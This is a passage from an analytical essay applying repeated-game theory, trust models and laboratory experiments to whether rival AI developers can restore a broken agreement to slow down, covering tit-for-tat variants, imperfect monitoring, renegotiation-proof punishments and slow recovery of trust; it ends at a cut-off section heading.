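A deeper problem with tit for tat is that whenever the threat of retaliation is strong enough to deter a deliberate breach, the victim gains nothing by carrying it out. After a breach, a victim that retaliates gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while one that forgives gets 3 every round. The threat deters a deliberate breach only if δ is at least two-thirds. Forgiving is better than retaliating if δ is above two-thirds, and equally good if δ is exactly two-thirds.

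Generous tit for tat adds random forgiveness. In the version that Boerlijst and colleagues describe, a player always answers restraint with restraint but retaliates against only two-thirds of defections, so an accident leads to two retaliations on average before someone forgives. With these payoffs, one in three is also the most that a player can forgive without making a breach worthwhile. A single breach gains 2 points, and a two-thirds chance of losing 3 points in the next round is an expected loss of exactly 2. If the offender discounts that loss even slightly, the breach is worthwhile. At δ = 0.9, the victim can forgive only about one breach in four.

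Contrite tit for tat makes forgiveness depend on who raced first. A player that races without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by restraining in the next round while the other retaliates. The retaliation does not count as a new offence. If A races by accident, B races in the next round while A restrains, and then both restrain. B gets 5 points in the round of retaliation, so it has an incentive to retaliate.

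This works only if both sides agree about what happened. If B wrongly believes that A raced, B retaliates and thinks it is justified. A sees the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, and they end up in the same alternating feud as under plain tit for tat. Two developers that disagree about whether a training run broke their agreement would be in this position.

Under a fourth rule, Pavlov, a player restrains if both players made the same move in the previous round and races otherwise. After an accident or a misreading, both race for one round and then return to restraint. But in the table above, a punishment of one round of mutual racing never deterred anyone, so a deliberate offender can breach, accept one bad round and breach again.

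| Rule | After one accidental breach | After one misread move | Lowest δ that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Endless alternation | Endless alternation | 0.67 |
| Generous, forgiving one in three | Two retaliations on average | Up to two on average | None below 1 |
| Contrite | One retaliation | Endless alternation | 0.67 |
| Pavlov | One round of mutual racing | One round of mutual racing, after one retaliation | None below 1 |

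Which rule does best depends on the other players' strategies. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare three rules when players sometimes make errors in carrying out their choices. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit for tat restored cooperation faster, without inviting exploitation, when the other players had adapted. Pavlov was not robust.

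Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations of populations that began with permanent defectors and had a slightly higher temptation payoff of 5.5. In 79 of them, contrite tit for tat or close variants took over. The simulations left out errors of perception, which contrite tit for tat handles poorly, and they let successful rules spread through a large population. A handful of AI developers may not get enough rounds for a similar takeover.

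### When nobody cheated and cooperation still breaks down

Competitors often cannot see each other's conduct, only something it affects. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) introduced the standard model of this problem for cartels. Several firms secretly choose how much to produce, and all of them see the market price. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also when demand happens to be weak, so the firms cannot tell from the price alone what caused a drop.

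The firms agree on a trigger price and hold their output down as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below it, they go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces gains a little immediately but makes a costly breakdown slightly more likely. The firms choose the output levels, the trigger price and the length of the breakdown so that these two effects balance.

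In equilibrium no firm cheats, but cooperation still breaks down whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand was the cause, since each can work out that cheating would have been unprofitable. They must still compete, because if they ignored low prices, overproduction would carry no risk and every firm would overproduce. In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each breakdown lasts ten weeks, so the agreement breaks down about once a year. They took these numbers from estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Later work tested the model on real cartels.

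The same logic carries over to the two developers. Suppose neither can see what the other is doing, but a warning sign, such as a surprisingly strong model release, appears with probability p when one of them races and f when both restrain. After a warning, both race for k rounds. Restraint is then worth keeping if

δ(1 − δᵏ)(p − 2f) ≥ 1 − δ.

False alarms weaken deterrence by making a warning less informative and the agreement itself less valuable. At δ = 0.9 with perfect information (p = 1, f = 0), two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a breach. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.05, four rounds are needed. Restraint then lasts 20 rounds on average before a false alarm interrupts it, and each developer gets about 2.7 points a round instead of 3. If f rises to 0.2, even permanent punishment does not deter a breach.

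Better verification therefore catches offenders, allows shorter punishments and makes unnecessary ones rarer. Green and Porter mention that the firms can also reduce breakdowns by restricting output less than would be ideal, which makes cheating less tempting. For AI developers, this would mean agreeing to a milder slowdown than they would choose if they could observe each other perfectly.

### The temptation to forgive

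When a punishment hurts both sides, both have a reason to cancel it. With the three-round punishment at δ = 0.9, for example, carrying it out just after a breach is worth 24.6 points to each developer, while forgiving at once is worth 30. The victim may well propose skipping the punishment, and the offender will accept. But if a developer expects the agreement to be restored this easily, the threat of punishment won't deter it from a breach.

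Farrell and Maskin (1989) turned this objection into a test in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where both would prefer to follow another part of the same plan. Permanent mutual racing as a punishment fails the test because both players would rather return to the start of the plan, where they were restraining. Any shorter period of mutual racing fails for the same reason.

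Green and Porter's firms have the same difficulty. Each knows that ignoring low prices would ruin the agreement in future, so they have a reason to want a rule against forgiveness. But they can still meet after a bad week and make one exception.

Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that hurts only the offender. For a set number of rounds, the offender shows restraint while the victim races, so the offender gets 0 points per round and the victim gets 5. If the offender refuses, the punishment starts again. The victim has no reason to forgive early, because ordinary cooperation would give it only 3 points. Contrite tit for tat is the one-round version of this punishment.

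The offender must prefer keeping the agreement to breaching it and, after a breach, must also prefer serving the penance to walking away. With the payoffs used here, those conditions are

3(δ + … + δᵏ) ≥ 2 and 3δᵏ ≥ 1.

One round of penance requires a δ of at least 0.67, and two rounds require 0.58. Three rounds require 0.69, because a less patient offender would keep racing rather than accept a penance that long. A longer penance can therefore make recovery less likely.

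More elaborate schedules do better. Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that Eric van Damme disproved a claim about the prisoner's dilemma in their early notes. He showed that mutual cooperation can be sustained at the same discount factors whether or not the players can renegotiate, which here means any δ of 0.5 or more.

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable in this respect. When Farrell and Maskin apply their test to two firms competing on price, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets almost a third of it. If they compete on quantity, each needs more than a ninth. A firm with a very small share has little to lose, so it is hard to punish without also hurting the other firm. An agreement that gave one AI developer hardly any of the benefits might fail for the same reason.

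Other economists have proposed further ways to keep a threat credible:

- The offender can pay the victim. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, show that if players are wealthy and patient enough, some agreement passes a stricter test, in which no other renegotiation-proof agreement is better for both.
- The group can expel the offender. This may hurt the remaining members too, which makes the threat doubtful, but *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* finds that it can still support cooperation, even with a fixed number of rounds.
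- A social norm can make forgiveness risky. In a model by Geir Asheim that Farrell and Maskin discuss, a player can pretend to accept a truce, cheat during it and then insist on returning to the original rules, under which the cheating goes unpunished. Fear of this trick keeps the players from agreeing to a truce.
- Players may accept a harsh phase if every alternative agreement would contain one that is just as bad. David Pearce took this view, and in his version the loss from renegotiation disappears as players become very patient.

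Economists still disagree about which test is right. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a later paper, calls the problem a longstanding challenge and offers a definition under which renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist. Most of this work concerns two players. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their tests suit larger groups, where some members could make a separate deal. For example, if one of six developers broke an agreement, two of the others might forgive it in exchange for access to its technology.

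Penance also requires the players to know who the offender is. In Green and Porter's model they cannot know this, and they cannot punish only the firm they suspect, because all the firms sell into the same market. AI developers are better placed, because they release distinct products and an inspector could examine each company separately.

### Where AI developers differ from the players in these games

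The most important difference between a repeated game and AI development is that the game resets after every round. An offender keeps its 5 points but starts the next round level with its rival. A developer that races for a few months may gain a better model, more customers and more money for chips, and may keep them all.

Suppose a single breach gives the offender an extra x points in every later round, including rounds of punishment. Permanent racing then deters a breach only if δ is at least 2/(4 − x). This threshold is 0.5 if there is no lasting lead, 0.67 if x is 1, and 1 if x is 2, at which point no punishment of this kind works.

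A lasting lead also reverses the usual effect of patience on temporary punishments. With no lead, two rounds of punishment are enough at a δ of either 0.9 or 0.99. With a lead worth half a point a round, it takes five rounds at 0.9 and thirty at 0.99, because greater patience makes a developer give more weight to the punishment but increases the weight it gives to a permanent lead even more.

The remedy is to eliminate the lead. Under the forgiving rule in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader does penance by waiting for its rival to catch up. But as the previous section showed, the leader will wait only if its lead is small.

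Another difference is that a disaster ends the game for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* finds that when trust is low, firms race until disaster strikes. Suppose that every round in which at least one developer races carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, and that δ is 0.9 before accounting for that risk. One round of mutual racing is then enough to deter a breach, which it was not without the risk of disaster. But if a breach does happen, the chance of disaster before restraint returns is about 10 percent with a one-round punishment and 19 percent with a three-round one. With permanent punishment, disaster is certain unless something else ends the race first.

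The danger also gives the victim more reason to forgive. Carrying out the three-round punishment now earns it 21.3 points instead of 24.6, while forgiving at once earns 30. Racing is a bad way to punish a breach in any case, because people who had no part in the agreement also face the risk. A fine or a one-sided halt by the offender would burden them less.

Models of repeated games usually assume that players see each move as soon as the round ends. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, permanent punishment deters it only if δ is at least 0.71. If it stays hidden for four, δ must be at least 0.84. A temporary punishment must also last longer than the breach went unnoticed. A developer that races in secret for four rounds and then faces four rounds of mutual racing loses no more than it gained, and discounting makes the earlier gains count for more than the later losses.

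Finally, the players need a stable understanding of the game. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, so that firms can form accurate expectations about one another and know what returning to the agreement would be worth. Frontier developers face changing technology, new competitors and shifting estimates of how much of the race is left. After a long breakdown, their payoffs and discount factor δ may have changed, and the original terms may no longer be enough to sustain cooperation.

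## Models in which lost trust is slow to return

After cooperation breaks down, developers may not return to restraint even if the payoffs and the terms of their agreement are unchanged. Developers act on what they expect of each other, and the breakdown changes those expectations. How long the change lasts depends partly on what they can learn about each other while they race.

### When racing hides the evidence

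In the stag hunt from the first section, a developer gets 4 points if both restrain, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it restrains alone. It should restrain only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain. Suppose a trust shock cuts A's and B's estimates of that chance from 0.9 to 0.5, so both race.

To see how much harder it is to restart restraint than to keep it, let b be the payoff of a developer that restrains alone, and p its belief that the rival will restrain. Restraint is the better choice when

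b > 2 − p/(1 − p).

| Belief that the rival will restrain | Lone restrainer's payoff must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −7 |
| 0.8 | −2 |
| 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |

When developers put a probability of 0.9 on others showing restraint, restraint survives unless the payoff for restraining alone falls from 0 to below −7. Once that probability has dropped to 0.5, restraint restarts only if the payoff rises above 1. Someone would therefore have to reduce the loss from stopping alone, perhaps by guaranteeing chips or customers to the first developer to stop.

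The belief does not recover by itself, because A learns nothing about B while both are racing. Suppose A thinks B is either willing (it would restrain if it expected A to) or unwilling (it would race whatever A did). While both restrain, each round is evidence to A that B is willing. Once A races, B has reason to race whichever kind it is, so A learns nothing from seeing B race and its belief stays at 0.5. B learns nothing about A for the same reason.

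A can break the deadlock by stopping alone and waiting to see whether B follows. Let q be the chance that B is willing, L the number of rounds before a willing B notices and follows, and δ the discount factor from the previous section. A gives up 2 points a round while it waits and gains 2 points a round afterwards if B follows. The test is worthwhile if

δᴸ(1 + q) > 1.

At δ = 0.9, A's belief q must exceed only 11 percent if B reacts after one round, but 37 percent if B takes three rounds and 88 percent if B takes six. If B takes seven rounds, no belief is high enough. A patient developer can therefore restart restraint from a low level of trust, provided its rival notices quickly. The example favors A because it assumes that A can resume racing on equal terms with B if the test fails, whereas a real developer would have fallen behind during the test.

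### How much trust a first stop needs

*Racing to Ruin* models a similar gamble in continuous time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that two firms advance at the same speed, each until it stops for good. Disaster can strike while either firm is still advancing. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and both keep earning. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random lag, so a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or the news is late.

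Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops racing. Trust in this model is the belief that the rival is not that type. A firm can trust its rival and still expect it to race, because even a trustworthy rival may race if it expects no one to join it in stopping.

The firms can stop in two ways. In a joint stop, both halt at a moment they have agreed on, without waiting for proof. In a sequential stop, one firm halts alone and hopes that the other will follow when it hears. These possibilities divide trust into three zones:

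- At low trust, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- At medium trust, a joint stop can hold, but so can a race that never ends. Neither firm would stop first on its own.
- At high trust, a joint stop can still hold, and stopping first becomes worthwhile whenever the rival seems too likely to hold out. Two trustworthy firms may still race for ever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises.

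Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the zones with a discount rate r of 0.1 and a hazard of 1. A firm's profit grows at a rate of α = 0.5 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of β = 0.25 with its rival's. For each unit of current profit, an immediate joint stop is then worth 10, racing for ever is worth 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. They express trust as odds. Converting their formulas to probabilities gives these boundaries:

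| Average lag before news of a stop | Low trust is below | High trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 time units | 7% | 26% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

The required trust is low because the technology is so dangerous that a firm loses little by stopping alone and gains a great deal if its rival stops too. With an average lag of 2 and trust of 50 percent, two trustworthy firms have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

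Faster news does not always help cooperation. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is trustworthy at 8.3 percent, a joint stop can hold when news takes 3.3 time units on average to arrive. Once the average lag falls below about 2.3, every equilibrium is a race. Below about 0.56, a joint stop becomes possible again.

A firm can cheat on a joint stop by racing on until it has proof that its rival stopped. Faster news makes this more attractive. If the rival does stop, waiting for proof is worth 4.4 at the longest lag in the table and 5.5 at a lag of 2, compared with 10 for stopping at once. At a trust of 8.3 percent and a lag of 3.3, the chance that the rival is trustworthy gives stopping at once an expected gain of 0.46 over waiting, and the chance that it is not gives an expected loss of 0.40. At a lag of 2 the gain is only 0.38, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. When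 news is very fast, a joint stop is no longer needed, because a firm can stop first and expect a trustworthy rival to follow almost at once.

In the illustration, this reversal happens only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. The illustration's discount rate, r, also violates the paper's condition that r must exceed α − β, which is 0.25 here. The reversal still occurs when r is 0.3, which meets the condition, but the less patient firms need more trust. With trust at 22 percent, a joint stop can hold at average lags of 3.3 and 2, fails at 1, and stopping becomes possible again at 0.5.

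In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark draws the lesson "trust, but verify" from the model, meaning that companies need to share information about their AI development and that there must be tools for checking it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these checks would cover. The model supports his reading at most levels of trust. However, it also implies that slightly better monitoring could leave rivals who barely trust each other worse off, if they had been relying on a joint stop.

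Trust and monitoring cannot fully replace each other. Even if news arrives instantly, stopping first is worthwhile only if a firm sees at least about a 5 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. If news takes more than 15 time units to arrive on average, stopping first is not worthwhile at any level of trust.

*Racing to Ruin* compares different levels of trust but does not model trust falling and then recovering, because every stop is permanent. Its zones still suggest how hysteresis could arise. At an average lag of 2, restraint can hold at any trust above 9 percent. Suppose a shock pushes trust between two firms below that level, they start racing, and trust then climbs back to 12 percent. The firms could now stop together, but they could also keep racing, and neither will stop first until trust passes 17 percent. This example goes beyond what Fudenberg and Koh prove, because firms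 in their model cannot resume after stopping.

Trust can also fall while a firm waits for news. Suppose that a trustworthy rival would have stopped at once, that news of this takes 2 time units on average to arrive, and that a firm still racing starts with 50 percent trust in its rival. If the firm has heard nothing after 2 time units, its trust should fall to 27 percent, and after 4 to 12 percent. Slow news can therefore make a rival that stopped at once look like the type that never stops.

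Fudenberg and Koh sketch an extension in which the past matters through the danger itself. If a technology leaves a permanent risk of disaster behind, stopping no longer makes firms safe. A firm then stops only when its profit would grow more slowly than

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the risk it already lives with and λ′ is how fast further progress raises that risk. With r = 0.1 and λ′ = 0.12, the cutoff is 0.6 if λ is 0.1, but only 0.3 if λ is 0.3. A firm whose profit would grow at a rate of 0.5 stops at the lower level of background risk and keeps racing at the higher one, because it has less of a future to protect. A long race could make firms harder to stop in this way even if they trusted each other completely.

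### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Even if developers learn nothing about each other from racing, news of a common danger might bring them back to restraint. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines when this fails. In the model, two competing AI labs each have a private system for detecting risk. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

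In what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, each lab fears losing its position in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high to be useful. Even compelling warnings then fail to start joint safety work. The paper also finds that labs can destroy trust in the evidence they share by selecting it to make a warning look more severe.

A breakdown of trust can lead developers to discount warnings that might have ended the race. As an example with invented numbers, suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. An honest rival would send a warning in 80 percent of cases where the danger is real and 10 percent where it is not. If B believes A is honest, a warning from A should raise B's estimate from 10 to 47 percent. If B sees an even chance that A would send the warning regardless, to get B to slow down, the same warning should raise the estimate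 only to 15 percent.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This may be because the lab would soon discover any exaggeration. The jailbreaks that Frontier Model Forum members exchange probably meet this condition, since a company can try them on its own models. A leader's warning about an unreleased system is harder to check, especially for the developers furthest behind.

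### How far conditions must improve

Evolutionary game theory offers a more direct test for hysteresis. Researchers simulate a large population in which successful strategies spread, slowly change a payoff in one direction, and then change it back. The population has hysteresis if the level of cooperation at a given payoff depends on whether the payoff is rising or falling. Cooperation returns late because cooperators do well only among other cooperators. The players in these simulations do not reason about each other or hold beliefs.

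In *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, Hintze and Adami (2012) simulated 1,024 players who met in groups of five. Each player could contribute one unit to a common pool. A synergy factor multiplied the pool, and all five shared the result equally, whether or not they had contributed. With a factor between 1 and 5, everyone does better if all contribute than if none do, but each player does better by keeping its unit. Players could also pay to fine those who contributed nothing.

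Hintze and Adami raised the synergy factor gradually and then lowered it. With fines available, cooperation collapsed at a factor of about 4.15 on the way down, but defection lasted well beyond that point on the way up. Without fines, the gap between the two switching points was much smaller. They show the gap in a graph but don't state its size. Their equations do give limits for very large populations. If cooperators punish every defection, a population of cooperators can resist small groups of defectors down to a factor of 1, and a population of defectors can resist small groups of cooperators up to a factor of 6. If cooperators punish half of all defections, the limits are 3 and 5.5.

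Punishment widens the gap because its effect depends on how many players use it. Everyone fines a lone defector among cooperators, whereas a lone punisher among defectors lowers its own payoff by fining many players and changes little. Hintze and Adami call punishment a two-edged sword because it stabilizes whichever state the population is already in.

They also found that punishment declines when it succeeds. Once nearly everyone cooperates, there is almost no one to fine, so players who would punish have no advantage over those who would not. Their share can then drift down until defectors are able to spread. An agreement among AI developers could lose its inspectors and legal staff in the same way, though companies, unlike these players, can foresee the danger.

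Position in a network can have a similar effect. In the model in *Cooperation in changing environments* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues, 2013), about 120,000 players each played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. A cooperator earned 1 from another cooperator, a defector earned b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The researchers raised and lowered b, the temptation to defect, in small steps.

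On random networks, the gap appeared over two ranges of temptation (b). As temptation rose, the largest block of steady cooperators held together until b reached about 1.16. By 1.23 it had shrunk to 15 percent of the network, and a small remnant lasted until about 2. When temptation came back down, the remnant did not grow much until b had fallen to about 1.6, so cooperation in that upper range was lower than on the way up. Between about 1.23 and 1.5, cooperation was nearly the same in both directions. Below 1.23 the gap reopened, because scattered blocks of cooperators took longer to join up than the large block had taken to break apart.

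Recovery was hardest on some networks with a few highly connected players. Almost complete cooperation returned there only when b fell below 1, so that defecting against a cooperator yielded less than cooperating. Only about 5 percent of networks of this kind showed strong hysteresis at first, but all 100 tested did when the researchers kept a few cooperators and defectors in the population so that neither strategy could die out.

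However, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found hysteresis only after cooperation had nearly vanished or become nearly universal. On random networks, the tipping point came when about 0.2 percent of the population, or some 240 players, still cooperated. If conditions improved before cooperation fell that low, it recovered along the same path it had followed down. On networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the process was always reversible.

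These thresholds do not carry over to half a dozen AI companies, where a single company that still shows restraint is already a large minority. Companies also do more than copy a successful neighbour. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues mention that the shape of the network made no difference when people played the prisoner's dilemma, which casts doubt on the mechanism for human players too. The role of the remaining cooperators may carry over, since two developers that continue to share warnings during a wider race give a renewed agreement something to build on.

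Not all such models show path dependence. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) let payoffs shift with the share of cooperators, so that defection stops being profitable once defectors have ruined the common resource. When the starting payoffs were those of a stag hunt, the outcome depended on how many players cooperated at first. When they were those of a prisoner's dilemma, the population settled at half cooperators from any mixed starting point. Cooperation returned because the resource had been ruined, without any repair of trust, so this kind of recovery would help little if the ruin were an irreversible disaster.

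### A simulated alliance

Few models represent how trust changes during and after a crisis. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) does so for the carmakers Renault and Nissan, which formed an alliance in 1999. In November 2018, the Japanese authorities arrested Carlos Ghosn, who had led Nissan's turnaround. Many observers suspected that Nissan's executives had arranged the arrest to prevent a closer union with Renault.

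Pant and Yu simulated 80 periods of roughly three months each, with trust measured from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.97 in the long cooperative phase before the crisis and 0.15 during the four periods of the crisis. Both companies cooperated throughout the periods that followed, but trust averaged only 0.22 over the first 15 and 0.43 in the most recent phase.

The slow return of trust follows largely from the model's equations. Good conduct closes at most 10 percent of the gap between current trust and full trust in each period. A severe breach removes at least three times that proportion of current trust, and more if one partner depends on the other. A breach also damages the offender's reputation. Just after the crisis this damage stands at 0.95, which slows the growth of trust to a twentieth of its usual speed, and the damage fades by only 2 percent a period. Pant and Yu call this effect a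 trust ceiling, although the formula only slows growth and sets no fixed upper limit.

Running the published equations again with one assumption changed at a time separates the two effects:

| Assumptions | Trust after 15 periods of recovery | After 24 periods |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Trust can grow as fast as it falls | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| No lasting damage to reputation | 0.77 | 0.90 |
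| Both changes | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Pant and Yu report 0.25 and 0.45 for the ends of the two recovery phases, so this reconstruction is close but recovers slightly too fast. The lasting damage to reputation accounts for more of the delay than the three-to-one ratio does. Without either assumption, trust returns almost completely in the time the published version takes to reach 0.31.

Pant and Yu report that their model passed 49 of 60 checks against the alliance's history, but these checks give little independent support for slow recovery because they also used that history to help set the parameters. They chose the 2 percent rate partly because commentators were still discussing the 2018 crisis in 2025, and they chose the rate at which trust grows partly because the recovery had been limited. They also tested 150 combinations of parameters, but the ranges they give for that search include no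 case in which trust grows faster than it falls. *Coopetition-Gym v1*, whose recovery task appeared in the first section, takes its trust rule from the same model, so it is not a second piece of evidence.

The simulation may also overstate the chance of recovery, because Pant and Yu fixed how well the companies behaved in each phase. Both companies therefore cooperate during the recovery however little they trust each other. In the stag hunt above, a trust of 0.22 would have led both to race, and neither would have behaved well enough for trust to grow.

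### When a breach should count for more than good conduct

Pant and Yu take the idea that trust falls faster than it grows from research on how people judge each other, which experiments can test. The same asymmetry can also follow from ordinary reasoning about evidence, without anyone assuming it. Suppose again that A wants to know whether B is willing to cooperate, and that even a willing developer sometimes breaks the rules by mistake. What a breach should do to A's belief depends on how A expects an unwilling developer to behave:

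| Willing developer restrains in | Unwilling developer restrains in | Rounds of restraint that offset one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of rounds | 70% of rounds | 5.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 5% | 0.4 |

Trust is slow to return if unwilling developers behave well most of the time, because good conduct is then weak evidence that a developer is willing to cooperate, while a breach is strong evidence that it is not. If unwilling developers almost always race and willing ones often slip, one round of restraint outweighs two breaches, and trust returns faster than it was lost.

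Frontier developers are probably closest to the top row. A company that intends to cheat has good reason to limit its breaches to work its rivals cannot observe. Better verification would make that harder and move the companies towards the middle row, where trust recovers as fast as it falls.

In the top row, one breach by B lowers A's belief that B is willing from 90 to 60 percent. Suppose A will hold back only if that belief is above two-thirds. One more round of restraint from B would raise it to 67 percent, just enough for A to hold back again. But A is now racing, so B has little reason to show restraint in that round.

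## Experiments on breaking and rebuilding cooperation

The models above rest on assumptions about how a developer reacts to a breach, an apology or a rival's lead. Researchers can observe such reactions by paying people to play similar games, disrupting their cooperation and recording what they do next. Most players are students and online volunteers, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to each other than of how companies do.

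### Patience after a first offence

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a Harvard laboratory. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points to give the partner between 3 and 8 points, depending on the version. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. When a game ended, players were matched with someone new. In the main versions, a computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was an accident.

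Players cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time when the rewards were high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 32 percent of the time when they were too low. Players were also slow to retaliate. After a partner's first defection, those in the high-reward versions still cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the next rounds, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors.

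This patience is reasonable once a partner has a good record. Suppose that half of all partners always mean to cooperate, half always mean to defect, and the computer reverses one move in eight. If a partner defects in the first round, there is a 13 percent chance that they meant to cooperate. The chance rises to 50 percent if the partner cooperated once before defecting, and to 88 percent if they cooperated twice.

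Players also had little to lose by being patient in this game. In the version with the highest reward, a player who cooperated for one more round lost 1.5 points on average. If that restored cooperation, the player gained 4.5 points in each later round, and the game lasted seven more rounds on average. A 5 percent chance of restoring cooperation was therefore enough to justify the loss. An AI developer that ignores a rival's first breach may lose much more, because the rival can keep the lead it gained.

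Many players followed rules that were slower to retaliate than those in the section on repeated games. A common one was tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Few used plain tit for tat or Pavlov, which theorists had favoured for games with errors. Tit for two tats doesn't retaliate after a single accidental defection, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, a developer that did this would average 4 points a round instead of 3.

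Players were less willing to return to cooperation once it had broken down. Fudenberg and colleagues looked at people who started by cooperating, were still cooperating when their partner defected, and then defected themselves. In games with errors, these players cooperated again in 18 to 33 percent of the rounds that followed, compared with 6 to 28 percent in games without errors. Cooperation therefore seems to have lasted mainly because players let a first defection pass, and less because they resumed cooperating after a breakdown. However, the pairs that broke down probably included more partners who meant to defect, so the low rates do not reflect only an unwillingness to forgive.

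Occasional errors did not visibly reduce cooperation. In the version with the highest reward, players cooperated 78 percent of the time when the computer made no errors, 82 percent when it reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. If AI developers react similarly, their agreement could survive occasional false alarms but not frequent ones.

FORRT's replication database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists Camerer and colleagues' 2016 replication of the study as successful. The database counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

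### Broken trust with and without a lie

A computer caused the accidents in that experiment, so players could learn nothing from them about a partner's character. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied deliberate offences in a laboratory. Some participants had a partner who behaved in an untrustworthy way, and others had a partner who behaved the same way and also deceived them.

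*Promises and Lies* reports that participants who had not been deceived trusted their partner again after seeing a consistent series of trustworthy actions. Those whom the partner had deceived never fully regained trust, even after a promise, an apology and the same series of actions. A promise to change restored trust faster, but it helped less if the partner had lied before.

The untrustworthy actions were the same in both groups, so the lasting damage came from the deception. One possible explanation is that someone who has lied is more likely to be the kind of partner described in the previous section, who is unwilling to cooperate but would still behave well most of the time. Good conduct is weak evidence when the partner may be of this kind, so the victim needs to see a longer record of it.

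This suggests that how an AI developer leaves an agreement affects its chances of returning. A company that announces the end of its pause should find it easier to regain its rivals' trust than one that trains in secret while claiming to pause. An agreement could therefore let members withdraw after giving notice, so that a member under pressure has an alternative to lying, but this would also make it easier to leave.

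In this experiment, "never" means within the participants' time in the laboratory, so the result doesn't show whether trust would return over months or years. The partner also behaved well by design, whereas a developer that has broken an agreement must decide to behave well without knowing whether anyone will respond. Companies, unlike individuals, can also replace the people who lied, but the experiment did not test whether rivals would then start afresh.

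### Getting a group to start again

Participants in *Promises and Lies* had to decide whether to trust one partner. In a race among several developers, each may be willing to stop but expect the others to continue. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) studied this kind of problem in *A Change Would Do You Good*.

Brandts and Cooper put participants in small groups, where each chose how much effort to make. Effort was costly, and the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, so working hard made sense only if a participant expected everyone else to work hard too. The game is a stag hunt with more players. Rewards were low at first, and most groups settled on little effort. Brandts and Cooper then raised the reward for coordinating by different amounts for different groups.

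Raising the reward increased effort, but large raises worked no better than small ones. This is surprising because, in the stag hunt, players need less trust in each other to choose restraint when the reward is larger. Perhaps any noticeable raise was enough because it gave everyone in the group a reason to try again at the same time.

When Brandts and Cooper later reduced the reward, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there, even though similar rewards had not produced that effort at the beginning. This is experimental evidence of hysteresis, in this case favouring cooperation. A temporary benefit for companies that hold back, such as a government contract open only to them, might restart restraint that continues after the benefit ends.

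That inference holds only if the companies are in something like a stag hunt. In Brandts and Cooper's game, nobody could gain by making less effort than the rest of a hard-working group. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would gain by racing as soon as the temporary benefit ended, unless it feared retaliation. The groups in the experiment also failed because their members were cautious, and nobody had broken a promise that the others needed to forgive.

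Sellers who fix prices have a reason to cheat, because each can win customers by undercutting the others. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) compared laboratory markets with different numbers of sellers, who either could or could not exchange messages. Sellers earned more when they could, regardless of how many were in the market. They used the messages to agree on prices and to settle conflicts.

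After the experimenters switched off communication, groups that had been able to talk continued to collude successfully. The sellers had apparently learned what to expect of each other and no longer needed to discuss it. Talks among AI developers could have a similar lasting effect. But the experimenters ended the talks, so no seller had reason to take the silence as a hostile act. If one developer walked out of talks, its rivals would probably draw conclusions about its intentions.

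### An AI race for a two-pound prize

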